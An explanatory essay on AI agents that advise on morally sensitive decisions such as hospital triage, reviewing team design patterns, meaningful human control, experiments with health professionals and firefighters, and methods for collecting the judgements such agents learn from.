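# Decision support learned from data for people who make morally sensitive decisions with AI agents

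## What it means for an agent to advise on a morally sensitive decision

In data-driven decision support, a software agent recommends what to do, based on what it has learned from data, and a person makes every decision. It matters most where people's lives, rights or fair treatment are at stake. In a hypothetical case, a doctor has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. A 45-year-old man has a 90% chance of surviving in the bed and a 60% chance on an ordinary ward. A 72-year-old woman has a 50% chance in the bed and a 10% chance on the ward. An agent processes both files and recommends giving the bed to the man. The doctor may follow the recommendation or give the bed to the woman.

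An agent here is a software system that observes a case and produces a recommendation or an action. A recommendation identifies one option to take, and it changes nothing until somebody acts on it. The decision is the act that commits, for example, a hospital bed to a patient. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that suggests a level of care for each incoming patient, computes the patient's chance of survival under each level, and explains its advice. The doctors still make every triage decision about which level of care each patient gets.

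A decision is morally sensitive when it affects people's welfare, rights or values and rules alone do not settle it. Moral sensitivity is partly a matter of degree. *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) describes a situation as morally sensitive once its moral aspects are important enough to require more than routine decision-making. Deciding which patient gets the last hospital bed meets that threshold, while booking a follow-up appointment rarely does.

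A morally sensitive decision, unlike an ordinary prediction, can't be checked against its outcome. Suppose a doctor has one bed for two patients and gives it to the man. Whether the woman will survive on the ward is hard to predict, but it will be known within a week. Even if he lives and she dies, that won't show whether the doctor chose rightly. Guidelines may not settle the choice either, since they may recommend admitting both patients. Competent people disagree about such choices for cultural, philosophical and personal reasons, so more data won't resolve the disagreement as it might if the cause were measurement error. Someone must still answer for the result, and an agent can't because it has no legal standing and can't be held to account. If none of the people around it had enough control to be fairly blamed, the result is what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

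People in other fields make decisions of the same kind. A transplant team decides which waiting patient will receive a donated organ. A child-protection worker decides whether a report of neglect justifies an investigation that could end with the child being removed from home. A judge ruling on bail weighs a defendant's liberty before trial against the risk of a missed court date or a new offence. A fire commander may have to decide whether to send a crew into a burning building to rescue someone who may already be dead. A military commander decides whether to attack when civilians may be nearby.

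### Three things an agent can learn from

An agent can learn from what people decided in real cases, from what people say they would decide in invented cases, or from what happened to people afterwards. Each case in the data has a label, which is the answer the model learns to reproduce. These sources are not interchangeable, because the label records a real decision in the first, a hypothetical decision in the second, and an outcome in the third. A builder can easily overlook this, since all three yield the same kind of table.

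Suppose the hospital's records contain 400 cases in which a younger and an older patient both needed the last bed, and the younger one got it in 300. A model fitted to those records estimates what the doctor's colleagues would do. The estimate reflects their experience, but also their habits, the pressure they were under on particular nights and any prejudice they shared. With invented cases, the builder can ask more people, including people who will never run a ward, and can include combinations of circumstances that are rare in practice. However, the answers show which choices people endorse when no real patient is involved and they are under no time pressure.

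Outcome records let the builder estimate who will survive, and expert opinion can be a poor substitute for them. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom died. Expert doctors coded the features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the features they had coded did predict survival. An agent trained to reproduce the severity ratings would have been useless for predicting survival, even if it matched the ratings exactly.

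Even accurate forecasts can't determine who should get the bed. The man is more likely to survive with it, by 90% to 50%. But the bed raises his chance of survival by 30 percentage points and the woman's by 40, so giving it to her results in 1.1 expected survivors out of the two patients, and giving it to him results in 1.0. Now suppose that he would live another 35 years if he recovered and she would live another 12. The bed then adds 10.5 expected years of life for him and 4.8 for her, which favors him again. The survival estimates are the same in each comparison. More outcome data wouldn't settle the matter, because somebody has to choose between counting lives and counting years, or decide that it matters that she arrived first.

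An adviser can collect the facts from one group of people and the values from another. Dawes describes how the researchers Hammond and Adelman did this for the Denver police, who in 1974 wanted a new handgun bullet that opponents thought needlessly destructive. Both sides had been arguing for or against particular bullets. The researchers instead asked the policymakers which properties mattered, and they named three: the power to stop someone from firing back, the probability of serious injury, and the danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then scored each bullet on these properties. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three equally and found a bullet with more stopping power than the standard one and less risk of injury, which the city council accepted. The researchers were lucky that one option beat the existing bullet on every property. No option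 is better on every property in the case of the two patients, and weighting the properties equally would itself be a moral position.

An agent can be built from answers to a different question than the one it advises on, as happened with the triage agent in van der Waa and colleagues' 2021 study. They described the agent as learning from doctors' past decisions. For the experiment, however, they had ten people without medical expertise assign care to 16 fictitious patients, with no limit on beds. The agent recommended the most frequent answer, or the next most frequent if that kind of care had run out. This was a reasonable shortcut for an exploratory study, but the agent then advised on the moral choice between two patients for one bed, which none of the ten had had to make.

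### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists were building statistical models of expert judges around 1970, long before the technique got its present name. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using eleven scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, he computed the weighted sum of the eleven scores that came closest to that psychologist's ratings. He then compared the psychologists and their models with the patients' actual diagnoses, and found that the model was more accurate than the psychologist for 86% of the psychologists.

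Goldberg's explanation was that people get tired, bored or distracted and rate the same profile differently on different days, whereas a weighted sum gives the same result every time. The gain was small. The models' average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31, against 0.28 for the psychologists. As a rough breakdown from his averages, applying the weighted sum consistently raised the correlation by a little over 0.07, and discarding whatever else the psychologists had noticed lowered it by a little under 0.05. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists did better than either the models or the individual psychologists, at 0.35, and modelling that average brought no further improvement. Goldberg also repeated a warning from earlier work that a model will copy any misconception its judges share, which still applies to any agent trained on human judgements.

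In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) called models of this kind "bootstrapping" models and distinguished them from "actuarial" models, which researchers fit to outcomes. His later results make it doubtful that bootstrapping captures much expertise. On Goldberg's patients, models whose weights were random except for having the correct sign reached an average correlation of 0.30. Forecasters still use the method, and *Improving out-of-population prediction* (Hardy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies it in combination with model assistance.

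Goldberg's work differs from advice about the bed in two ways. First, he wanted the model to take over from the judge, whose time was expensive. Second, although he proposed the method for situations where nobody has outcome data, he had to test it where a diagnosis existed, because otherwise "more accurate" would have had no meaning. No such diagnosis exists for who ought to get the bed. A model of the doctors' choices can still be more consistent than the doctors, but if it consistently prefers the younger patient, it may be consistently wrong.

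*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, one of the first computer advisers on medical ethics, a prototype for health-care workers facing a dilemma. It started from prima facie duties, which bind unless a weightier duty overrides them, and needed a way to decide which duty prevails when they conflict. Anderson and colleagues had a program infer this from ethicists' intuitions about particular cases, using inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces explicit rules instead of numerical weights. The type of dilemma they chose allowed 18 combinations of three duties, and four training cases were enough to yield a principle that covered the rest. Learning the principle from so few cases is impressive, but 18 possible cases is a very small number, and someone must first translate a real patient's situation into one of them.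 In the *METHAD* project at the Technical University of Munich, Meier, Hein and colleagues later built an algorithm to advise on a wider range of dilemmas in medical institutions.

The name "data-driven decision support" comes from researchers at TNO, a Dutch institute for applied research, and Delft University of Technology. They design ways to divide moral work between people and agents, and describe each as a team design pattern, a reusable description of who does what, with its requirements, advantages and disadvantages. The 2020 paper by van der Waa and colleagues has no pattern called data-driven decision support. In the most similar pattern, the agent works alone until it detects a morally sensitive situation, then calls in a person and may suggest a decision in line with past desirable outcomes. Data-driven decision support is the first of three patterns in the 2021 paper, and the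 only one in which the person makes all the decisions. The agent needs no explicit model of moral values because it stands in for the many people whose decisions it learned from.

### Meaningful human control

A doctor who must approve an agent's recommendation before it takes effect does not necessarily control the decision. The idea of meaningful human control grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons, where critics feared that nobody would be answerable for an unlawful killing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that being present in the process is not enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is present but controls nothing that matters. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

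Tracking requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would have been different if those reasons or facts had been different. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this with a thermometer, whose mercury responds to changes in temperature but not to changes in humidity alone. A system can get good results without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very well by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. A triage agent could go wrong in a similar way if it favoured married patients. Van der Waa and colleagues give this as an example of a bias that an explanation might help a doctor to notice.

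The condition applies to the doctor and the agent together. If the 72-year-old woman has refused intensive care in writing, and the agent has no input for such refusals, her refusal can't change its recommendation but can still change the doctor's decision. This is the best argument for letting an agent only advise, and it holds only as long as the doctor keeps looking for information the agent lacks. In their 2020 paper, van der Waa and colleagues worried that a person who relies on the agent for everything except the final decision may widen the responsibility gap.

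The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. They might be the doctor's, the hospital's, the legislature's or the patient's, so people who accept the condition can disagree about whether a given system meets it. Control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. To win an advantage, a commander might knowingly use a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. The commander has the weapon under control in this sense and is culpable because of that control.

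Tracing requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who properly understands it. The same person must be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and to see that others may legitimately hold him or her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them meets the condition, because each lacks one of the two kinds of understanding. The same problem can arise in the hospital if the developer knows that the agent learned from cases with no shortage of beds but the doctor who signs for the decision does not.

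For this reason they give users a duty to check, before any emergency, whether the system will allow them to do what they ought to do. A pilot has this duty with an aircraft's automatic systems, although every pilot also depends on engineers and inspectors. Designers have a matching duty to make the check feasible. On the ward, the doctor would need to find out before the first night shift which data the agent learned from and which facts about a patient it cannot take as input. The builder would have to supply that information in a form a doctor can use.

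## Deciding whether the agent should advise, share the work or decide

The hospital has to decide how much the triage agent may do before anyone collects data for it. The agent could advise the doctor on every patient, handle the routine patients and pass the difficult ones to the doctor, or assign every bed itself. These arrangements need different models, so switching later may mean collecting the data again. Van der Waa and colleagues described the three arrangements as team design patterns in 2021.

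| | Data-driven decision support | Dynamic task allocation | Supervised autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent learns first | How people decide such cases | Which cases are morally sensitive | Which values should settle a case |
| Who makes routine decisions | Person | Agent | Agent |
| Who makes morally sensitive decisions | Person | Person | Agent |
| What the agent explains | Its advice | How it divided the cases, and its own decisions | Its decisions |
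| How the person corrects it | Rejects the advice | Takes the case back | Changes the values before the next session |

### How each pattern works

In data-driven decision support, the agent learns by observing people at work or from answers they give to train it. It gives the doctor a recommendation and survival estimates, and shows how likely the recommendation is to be correct and which features of the patient counted most. If the doctor is about to choose a different option, the agent explains why it didn't recommend that option.

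This pattern requires that the agent has learned accurately enough how people decide and that its explanations match how it arrived at its advice. If it fails on both, the advice will often be wrong and the doctor will have no way of noticing.

Van der Waa and colleagues expected the doctor to experience complete control, feel supported by the people who taught the agent, and value the extra information. As disadvantages, they expected that the advice would bias the doctor unnoticed, that the workload would stay the same, and that a doctor under time pressure would ignore the explanations. A doctor can feel in complete control even while the advice is steering the decision. The pattern suits work in which a person must experience full control and nobody can write down an explicit model of the relevant values. It doesn't suit decisions that are needed faster than a person can make them.

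In dynamic task allocation, people first teach the agent what makes a decision morally sensitive. For example, if two patients need intensive care and only one bed is left, the agent passes both cases to the doctor and goes on assigning the other patients. The doctor can take back any case or hand one to the agent. The agent has to recognise that a moral value is at stake, but it doesn't have to weigh that value against another, so a simpler model is enough. The doctor makes fewer decisions but must check how the agent has divided the cases. A doctor who doesn't have time to check may feel in control while the agent makes moral decisions that nobody designed it to make.

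In supervised autonomy, the doctor answers questions about values before the shift, and the agent applies the answers to every patient. The doctor watches, asks for explanations of some decisions, and revises the values afterwards. Supervised autonomy needs a more complete model than the other two arrangements, because the agent has to resolve moral conflicts as well as spot them. Van der Waa and colleagues had in mind tasks such as missile defence, where people are too slow, and underground search and rescue, where the connection to the agent may fail. They expected people to dislike the supervisory role and to lose track of many decisions.

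### What health professionals did with the advice

In November 2020, van der Waa and colleagues had seven health professionals try the patterns in a simulation of a hospital during a pandemic. Four had experience of triage as volunteers and three worked in hospitals. Each professional first worked alone, sending 16 patients to intensive care, to a ward or home. They then did the same with 16 new patients under each pattern, always in the order of the table. Patients got sicker while they waited. The professionals thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. A technical fault kept one professional from trying dynamic task allocation.

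The advisory pattern was the most popular, although the paper's counts disagree. Three professionals preferred it outright and two wanted it combined with dynamic task allocation, but five ranked it first, and according to a later passage all seven preferred it. Six liked supervised autonomy least because they couldn't directly influence the decisions. The fixed order weakens this comparison, because most of the professionals had already triaged 48 patients by the time they reached supervised autonomy and may have been tired.

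When a recommendation matched the participants' own first opinion, they took it as confirmation. When it didn't, many changed their decision. They assumed the agent represented what doctors in general decide, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best." Another ignored the explanations for the same reason. In fact, the recommendations came from the ten lay people, so experienced professionals were deferring to non-experts who had answered an easier question. The feeling of support from other people, which is considered an advantage of the pattern, had led to over-reliance.

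Five of the professionals missed the survival estimates, which the agent no longer showed when they moved on to dynamic task allocation. This suggests that much of what they valued was the information, not the recommendation. A hospital could supply survival estimates without a recommendation, so the doctor would have none to defer to.

Dynamic task allocation felt faster, and one professional deliberately left patients with the agent so that they would get care sooner. But five found it hard to keep an overview. They felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own, because each patient the agent sent to intensive care took a bed that one of theirs might need. This is a weakness in the pattern itself, since routine and morally sensitive decisions aren't independent when they draw on the same beds. An agent that assigns the second-to-last bed as a routine decision helps create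 the dilemma over who gets the last one.

The professionals also felt less responsible as the agent did more. Their agreement that they felt responsible for the patients' well-being averaged 4.58 out of 5 with advice and 4.16 with dynamic task allocation. Six or seven answers are too few to establish such a small difference, but in the interviews, too, people felt responsible for their own decisions and not for the agent's. None of the professionals felt that answering questions about their values beforehand had given them control.

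### Three ways to measure control

In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (2025), Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues repeated the triage simulation with 21 people from outside medicine. They ran it in February 2021, when many people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would run out of beds. The simulated hospital had three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. Everyone worked alone first and then tried the three patterns in random order, which avoids the problem of the fixed order. The researchers warned participants that the agent's advice might contain errors.

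They divided meaningful human control into three parts that they could measure:

- Subjective control is how far people feel in control. Participants filled in a questionnaire and said how content they were with four of their decisions, picked at random.
- Normative control is how far the team follows outside rules. The measure was the share of decisions that complied with a simplified version of the Dutch triage guidelines.
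- Moral control is how far the team acts on the person's own values. The researchers compared the decisions with what each participant had said beforehand about age, gender, marital status and profession.

Across all conditions, 54% of decisions complied with the guidelines. Compliance was highest with dynamic task allocation, followed by the advisory pattern, then supervised autonomy, then working alone. Every difference was statistically significant except the one between supervised autonomy and working alone.

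The 54% figure looks worse than it is. There were often too few beds to give patients the care the guidelines called for. An ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience had also judged each patient separately, without considering how many beds were free. Sending a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to keep a bed for somebody sicker would therefore count as a violation, even if it was the wiser decision.

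More simulated patients survived with the advisory pattern and dynamic task allocation than with supervised autonomy. The statistical tests suggest that survival was highest with the advisory pattern, which would reverse the order found for compliance. If so, the better pattern depends on whether the hospital cares more about following the guidelines or about the number of survivors. The survival figures came from a simple model of patients' health that the researchers do not claim is medically valid.

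Participants also rated their moral load, the effort of considering and applying moral principles. It was lower with supervised autonomy than in any other condition. Advice didn't measurably reduce it compared with working alone, so these results give a hospital no reason to expect that an adviser will make these decisions less distressing for its doctors.

According to the paper's abstract, participants "were able to exercise more control" when they received advice or shared the work, but neither their self-rated control nor their contentment differed significantly between conditions. The claim makes sense only if compliance with the guidelines counts as control. However, the test of self-rated control covered only 19 people and could easily have missed a real difference. One of the questions was also a poor measure of control, because it asked whether care had ended up well distributed,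 and someone could agree with that without having controlled anything.

The measure of moral control failed. Scores could range from −1, when decisions went against a participant's stated values, to +1, when they matched. The averages were between −0.22 and 0.12 and did not differ significantly from zero. Van den Bosch and colleagues mainly blame their method of asking about values directly, for example whether people under 60 should have priority for a bed, instead of letting participants show their values by deciding cases.

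The scoring may also have been at fault. Under supervised autonomy, the agent made every decision using a rule that included each participant's answers, yet the score was still −0.14. The rule gave most weight to the severity of symptoms, which probably outweighed everything else in it. But a measure that fails to detect values programmed into an agent is unlikely to detect them in a person's decisions.

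This failure also affects the comparison of the patterns. Dynamic task allocation and supervised autonomy both relied on a model built from those answers, and supervised autonomy relied on it for every decision. The poor results for supervised autonomy therefore apply to a simple agent with a doubtful model of people's values, and a better agent might do better.

### How many cases to pass to a person

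An agent that shares the work needs a way to estimate how morally sensitive a case is, and a threshold above which the case goes to a person. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, built such a model for firefighting and tested two thresholds. Expert firefighters in Rotterdam named the features that mattered for four kinds of decision, one of which was whether to send firefighters in to rescue a critically injured victim. Then 54 people rated the moral sensitivity of described situations from 0 (not sensitive) to 6 (extremely sensitive). The researchers fitted a linear equation for each kind of decision. For the rescue it was:

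sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.050 × (minutes the building can still burn before collapsing) − 1.91 (if the temperature is below the safety threshold) − 0.48 (if the victim is close to the source of the fire)

When the temperature is above the safety threshold and the victim is far from the source, the predicted sensitivity is 3.47 with 60 minutes left, 4.47 with 40 and 5.47 with 20. One agent passed a decision to the person when the prediction exceeded 3.5, and the other only when it exceeded 5.0. Both agents would therefore decide for themselves at 60 minutes and pass the decision to the person at 20, but only the first would pass it on at 40. The researchers chose 3.5 and 5.0 to lie on either side of 4.2, the point at which the raters, on average, stopped being comfortable with an agent deciding.

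Seventy-two participants, recruited from the researchers' university and personal contacts, then worked with both agents in simulated fires lasting up to 15 minutes. The less autonomous agent left 71% of decisions to them, and the more autonomous one left them 19%. Participants rated the less autonomous agent as more ethical and sincere (effect size 0.36) and agreed more with how it divided the decisions (0.33). The largest effect was that they overrode its division less often (0.63). They rated the two agents as about equally competent.

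Verhagen and colleagues also calculated a score for meaningful human control from five measures, including how well participants followed the situation and understood the agent. Each participant's score was the lowest of the five. The less autonomous agent gave people nearly four times as large a share of the decisions, but their average score was only slightly higher, at 51 out of 100 compared with 47 for the more autonomous one (effect size 0.26).

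The evidence that people prefer to be more involved is also weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed that the agents differed. Of those, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference.

Each participant also saw one of three kinds of explanation when the agent allocated a decision. The basic version gave the situation, the options and the predicted sensitivity. A second version added how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, and a third added the possible good and bad consequences of each option. Participants who saw the consequences overrode the allocation more often (effect size 0.34), mostly by taking decisions for themselves. With the more autonomous agent, they did this more often as sensitivity rose above about 4.1. Overall, the kind of explanation was only weakly associated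 with the kind of intervention (0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1). Explanations did not significantly affect trust or the score for human control.

The more autonomous agent kept some decisions whose predicted sensitivity was 4.2 or higher, which a person should have made by the raters' standard. Participants could take back any of these decisions by pressing a button, but on average they did so only 27% of the time. The option to intervene is therefore a poor substitute for a threshold that sends the right cases to a person.

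### Choosing a pattern

Simulations of this size are good at showing how an arrangement can fail. If experienced professionals in a simulation defer to an agent without knowing who taught it, or people leave sensitive decisions with an agent although they could take them back, the same may happen on a real ward. The simulations can't show how often it would happen. They also can't show which pattern is best in general, because the ranking depends on how good the agent is, how fast patients arrive and what the researchers count as success. Sessions of an hour or two reveal little about how people behave after months with an agent. A hospital would learn more by running its own simulation with its own staff and the agent it plans to use. Van der Waa and colleagues have published the code for theirs.

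Time is the easiest condition to check. Suppose a doctor needs four minutes to examine a case and one more to consider the advice. Ten cases an hour would take 50 minutes, so the advisory pattern is feasible. Twenty would take 100 minutes, and the doctor could keep up only by approving recommendations unread. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who lack meaningful control and are in the process merely to absorb the liability.

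Now suppose the agent passes five of the 20 cases to the doctor and keeps 15. The five take the doctor 25 minutes. If checking each of the other 15 takes one minute, the total is 40 minutes. If it takes three, the total is 70 and the doctor again falls behind. A hospital should therefore measure how long checking takes before assuming that sharing the work will save time.

Sharing the work can go well. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, describes a study by Hemmer and colleagues in which an agent that delegated to people improved both performance and satisfaction, whether or not people knew it was delegating. But with morally sensitive cases, the worst error is for the agent to keep a case it should have passed on. If three of the agent's 15 cases should have gone to the doctor, and the doctor took them back at the rate found in the firefighting study, the doctor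 would catch fewer than one of the three on average.

The advisory pattern is the best default for morally sensitive decisions because it needs no explicit model of values, and a bad recommendation harms nobody unless a person acts on it. Advice can still fail unnoticed. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* reports a triage experiment in which participants did not make up for the bias of an agent that advised them. The hospital should choose the advisory pattern whenever the doctor has time to form an opinion on each case before considering the advice.

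If there isn't enough time for that, the agent can take over the kinds of cases that doctors have agreed in advance are routine, and advise on the rest. Four of the seven health professionals were interested in a combination like this. The hospital should first test how often the agent keeps a case it ought to pass on, and set the threshold for passing cases on low enough that the agent errs towards asking the doctor. It should also have the agent call the doctor before only one bed is left.

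The agent should make morally sensitive decisions itself only if waiting for a person would do more harm than its mistakes, and only after the people who will answer for those decisions have checked it on realistic cases. Those people should also decide what the supervisor will be able to do. In an experiment on human oversight, *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that what the supervisor could do significantly affected how much moral responsibility participants assigned to the supervisor and the system. If the agent doesn't pass the check, the hospital needs more staff or a simple rule that everyone can inspect, and it shouldn't ask doctors to sign for decisions they have no time to make.

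## Collecting the judgements the agent learns from

Once the hospital has decided on an agent that advises, it needs judgements for the agent to learn from. It must choose who judges, what form their answers take and exactly what to ask them. Each of these choices can change which patient the agent recommends for the last bed.

### Whose judgements count

Intensive-care doctors are an obvious source of medical judgements for a triage agent because they know better than most people how a frail patient tends to fare after weeks on a ventilator. But being able to predict who will survive gives them no special authority on whether a parent should come before a childless patient. Specialists may agree. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which kidney specialists seemed to put patients' health first and preferred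 to leave social considerations to policymakers.

Specialists are also few, so one person's misjudgement can distort a model and may then spread through it to colleagues. Ten Broeke, Hulscher and colleagues (2021) warn of this in *BAIT*, an article on building decision support from experts' choices. They recommend selecting experts carefully and including enough of them to limit the effect of any one person's errors. They also recommend having experts answer in pairs where possible, such as a surgeon with a specialist in newborns.

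The public pays for the hospital and may one day need its beds, so it has a claim to help decide how the hospital shares them out. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) describes a method that took its priorities from paid online workers, but cautions that they may not represent the general population. It adds that people giving judgements should have access to expert advice, for example on the prognosis of someone whose skin cancer is in remission. Even a representative sample could share a prejudice against a minority of patients.

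Patients and their families live with the results, and they know things that doctors may overlook, such as what years of dialysis are like. But they have a stake in particular answers, and the sickest patients often can't take part.

A hospital that trains the agent on its own past decisions is also choosing whose judgements the agent learns from, namely those of the doctors who were on duty. This is the cheapest option and the only one that uses real decisions, but nobody chose those doctors to represent anyone else.

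The choice matters because these groups disagree. Keswani and colleagues cite a study in which ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred significantly different policies for allocating organs. One solution is to ask each group only the questions it is best placed to answer, as the researchers did for the Denver police. Doctors would estimate each patient's chances, and a mixed group of staff, patients and local residents would judge who should come first given those chances. The hospital should look at each group's answers separately before combining them, because an average can hide a disagreement that people ought to settle openly.

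### Participation at a food charity

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let the people involved in a food charity build the model that would advise it. The charity, 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh, has volunteers collect surplus food from donors such as grocery shops and deliver it to organisations such as food pantries. A dispatcher on the charity's staff picks the recipient for each donation. Choosing the nearest recipient saves the volunteer a long drive, but a recipient further away may serve poorer people.

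Over a year, the researchers worked with staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors, and built 23 individual models. Participants first compared 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients, which differed in up to eight factors, including travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since the last donation. A program used these answers to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each factor. Those who continued also wrote their own scoring rule and compared it with the learned model, using their answers to 50 new pairs. Ten of the 15 people who reached this stage chose the learned model to represent them, and five chose their own rule.

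The researchers combined the models with a voting method called the Borda rule. Each model ranks every possible recipient. If there are 100, the first gets 99 points, the second gets 98 and the last gets none. A dispatcher sees the twelve recipients with the highest totals and makes the decision.

Participants also said how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. They gave staff the most because staff knew the whole operation. The researchers split each group's share equally among its members, so each of the three staff members had about as many votes as five of the eight people from recipient organisations. The people who already run a service can therefore still have the most influence, even when everyone has a model.

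*WeBuildAI* reports a test on 1,760 past donations. Compared with the dispatchers, the algorithm chose recipients in poorer areas (a median poverty rate of 21.6%, against 18.3%) and shortened the median trip from 6.15 miles to 5.5. It also spread donations more evenly. On a scale from 0, where every recipient gets the same number, to 100, where one recipient gets them all, the dispatchers scored 68 and the algorithm 42. Picking recipients at random was more even still, at 32, so evenness alone wouldn't justify building a model. Because the test replayed old records, it can't show whether dispatchers would follow the advice or recipients would accept the food.

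The people who eat the food had no models of their own. Lee and colleagues explain that they generally knew nothing about how the food reached them, and that the charity didn't have their contact details for privacy reasons, so staff of the recipient organisations represented them instead. All but one of the participants were white, and those from outside the charity had volunteered in response to an email. A hospital that relied on volunteers for its judgements would probably miss similar groups. To include them, it would have to seek out former patients and bereaved families and pay them for their time.

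### What past records leave out

The charity's records would have been a poor source of judgements. A fifth of the recipients had received 70% of the donations. According to *WeBuildAI*, this wasn't a conscious strategy, and happened partly because dispatchers tended to remember recipients they had chosen recently. An agent trained on those records would have learned to recommend the recipients that dispatchers remembered most easily.

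Records are also misleading when they leave out the reasons for a decision. Suppose that in 120 of the hospital's 400 past cases, the older patient had told the doctor that she didn't want intensive care, the doctor didn't record this, and the younger patient got the bed. In the other 280 cases the doctors had a real choice, and they chose the younger patient 180 times, or 64% of the time. A model fitted to all 400 cases will estimate the figure at 75% and attribute the whole preference to age. Adding more records with the same omission wouldn't correct the error.

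Outcome records have a different gap, because the hospital knows how patients fare in intensive care only if they got a bed there. Suppose 100 patients have files that look identical. The doctors admit the 40 who seem strongest at the bedside, and 32 of them survive. If 24 of the other 60 would also have survived in intensive care, the true survival rate there for patients with such files is 56%, but the records show 80%. The agent will overestimate the next such patient's chance of survival, and testing it on other admitted patients won't reveal the problem.

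Builders can sometimes fill this gap by finding cases in which something close to chance decided who was admitted, such as a bed becoming free unexpectedly. If they find none, they should restrict the survival forecasts to the kinds of patients the hospital has treated.

### Building a choice experiment

Invented cases avoid these gaps because the builder decides what the judges see. In the simplest form, judges rate one case at a time, as the 54 raters in the firefighting study did. Ratings are quick, but they don't force the judge to choose between patients, so a judge can give two patients top priority when there is only one bed. Judges may also use the scale differently, so that one judge's 4 means the same as another's 5. A pairwise comparison, in which the judge must choose one of two options, is closer to the doctor's decision. It shows which patient the judge prefers but not how strongly.

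In a choice experiment, researchers also plan which cases to present. In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) built one about whether to continue life-sustaining treatment for patients already in intensive care. They first asked doctors from two Amsterdam hospitals what mattered in such decisions. This produced twelve attributes (features that vary from case to case), including age, frailty, expected lung damage and whether the patient or family would accept living with a disability.

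The researchers gave each attribute two to four levels. Age, for example, could be 40, 55, 70 or 85. These levels combine into 124,416 different patients, and no doctor can judge more than a tiny fraction of them. Thoral and colleagues therefore used software to find an efficient design, a small set of cases for which doctors' answers reveal as much as possible about the weights. In such a design, the levels of an attribute appear about equally often, and the attributes don't vary together. If every old patient were also frail, nobody could tell from the answers whether age or frailty had led doctors to stop treatment.

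Next, the builder removes implausible cases, such as a baby born at 24 weeks who weighs 1,500 grams, because judges who see such a case may stop taking the exercise seriously. But weight and gestational age will then vary together in the remaining cases, which makes their effects harder to separate.

A pilot then shows whether the judges understand the cases. Twenty-three doctors completed the Amsterdam pilot. Based on their feedback, the researchers clarified the attributes and replaced narrative descriptions with forms that listed each attribute. Forms ensure that every judge sees the same facts, but they also prompt judges to consider the listed attributes.

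In the final experiment, doctors each decided 25 cases, choosing whether to continue treatment, continue it for a trial week or withdraw it. The researchers invited 75 doctors, and 36 completed the experiment. Privacy rules kept the researchers from collecting demographic or cultural information, so it is hard to know whether the 36 resembled the colleagues who didn't take part.

The form of the question can also change the answer. One of the food charity's staff focused on travel time when she compared pairs of recipients, because the comparisons reminded her of daily operations. When she wrote a scoring rule, she gave more weight to income and poverty. Ten Broeke and colleagues prefer to infer weights from choices because people find it hard to explain their decisions, although three of the five have ties to a company that sells this method. But a participant from one of the recipient organisations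 trusted the rule he had written more than the model learned from his choices, even though the model predicted 90% of his answers and the rule 76%. Asking people both ways lets them notice such conflicts and decide which answer they stand by.

### What the label means

A builder could ask doctors whether each patient is frail, then apply a rule that frail patients don't get the last bed. Or the builder could show doctors the rule and ask whether it excludes each patient. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that these methods give different results, though they look equivalent.

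The researchers invented rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of online workers reported which of the features each item had, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a worker reported any of the three. Another group saw the rule and said whether each item broke it. The researchers used 2,000 items for each rule, and 20 people from each group judged every item.

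The share of people whose answers amounted to a violation was higher among those asked factual questions than among those asked to judge violations, on average by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. They differed significantly on 63% of the meals for which the factual answers were divided. The rule for counting violations doesn't explain the gap, because people judging violations also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. Telling the people answering factual questions what the judgement was for didn't remove the gap either.

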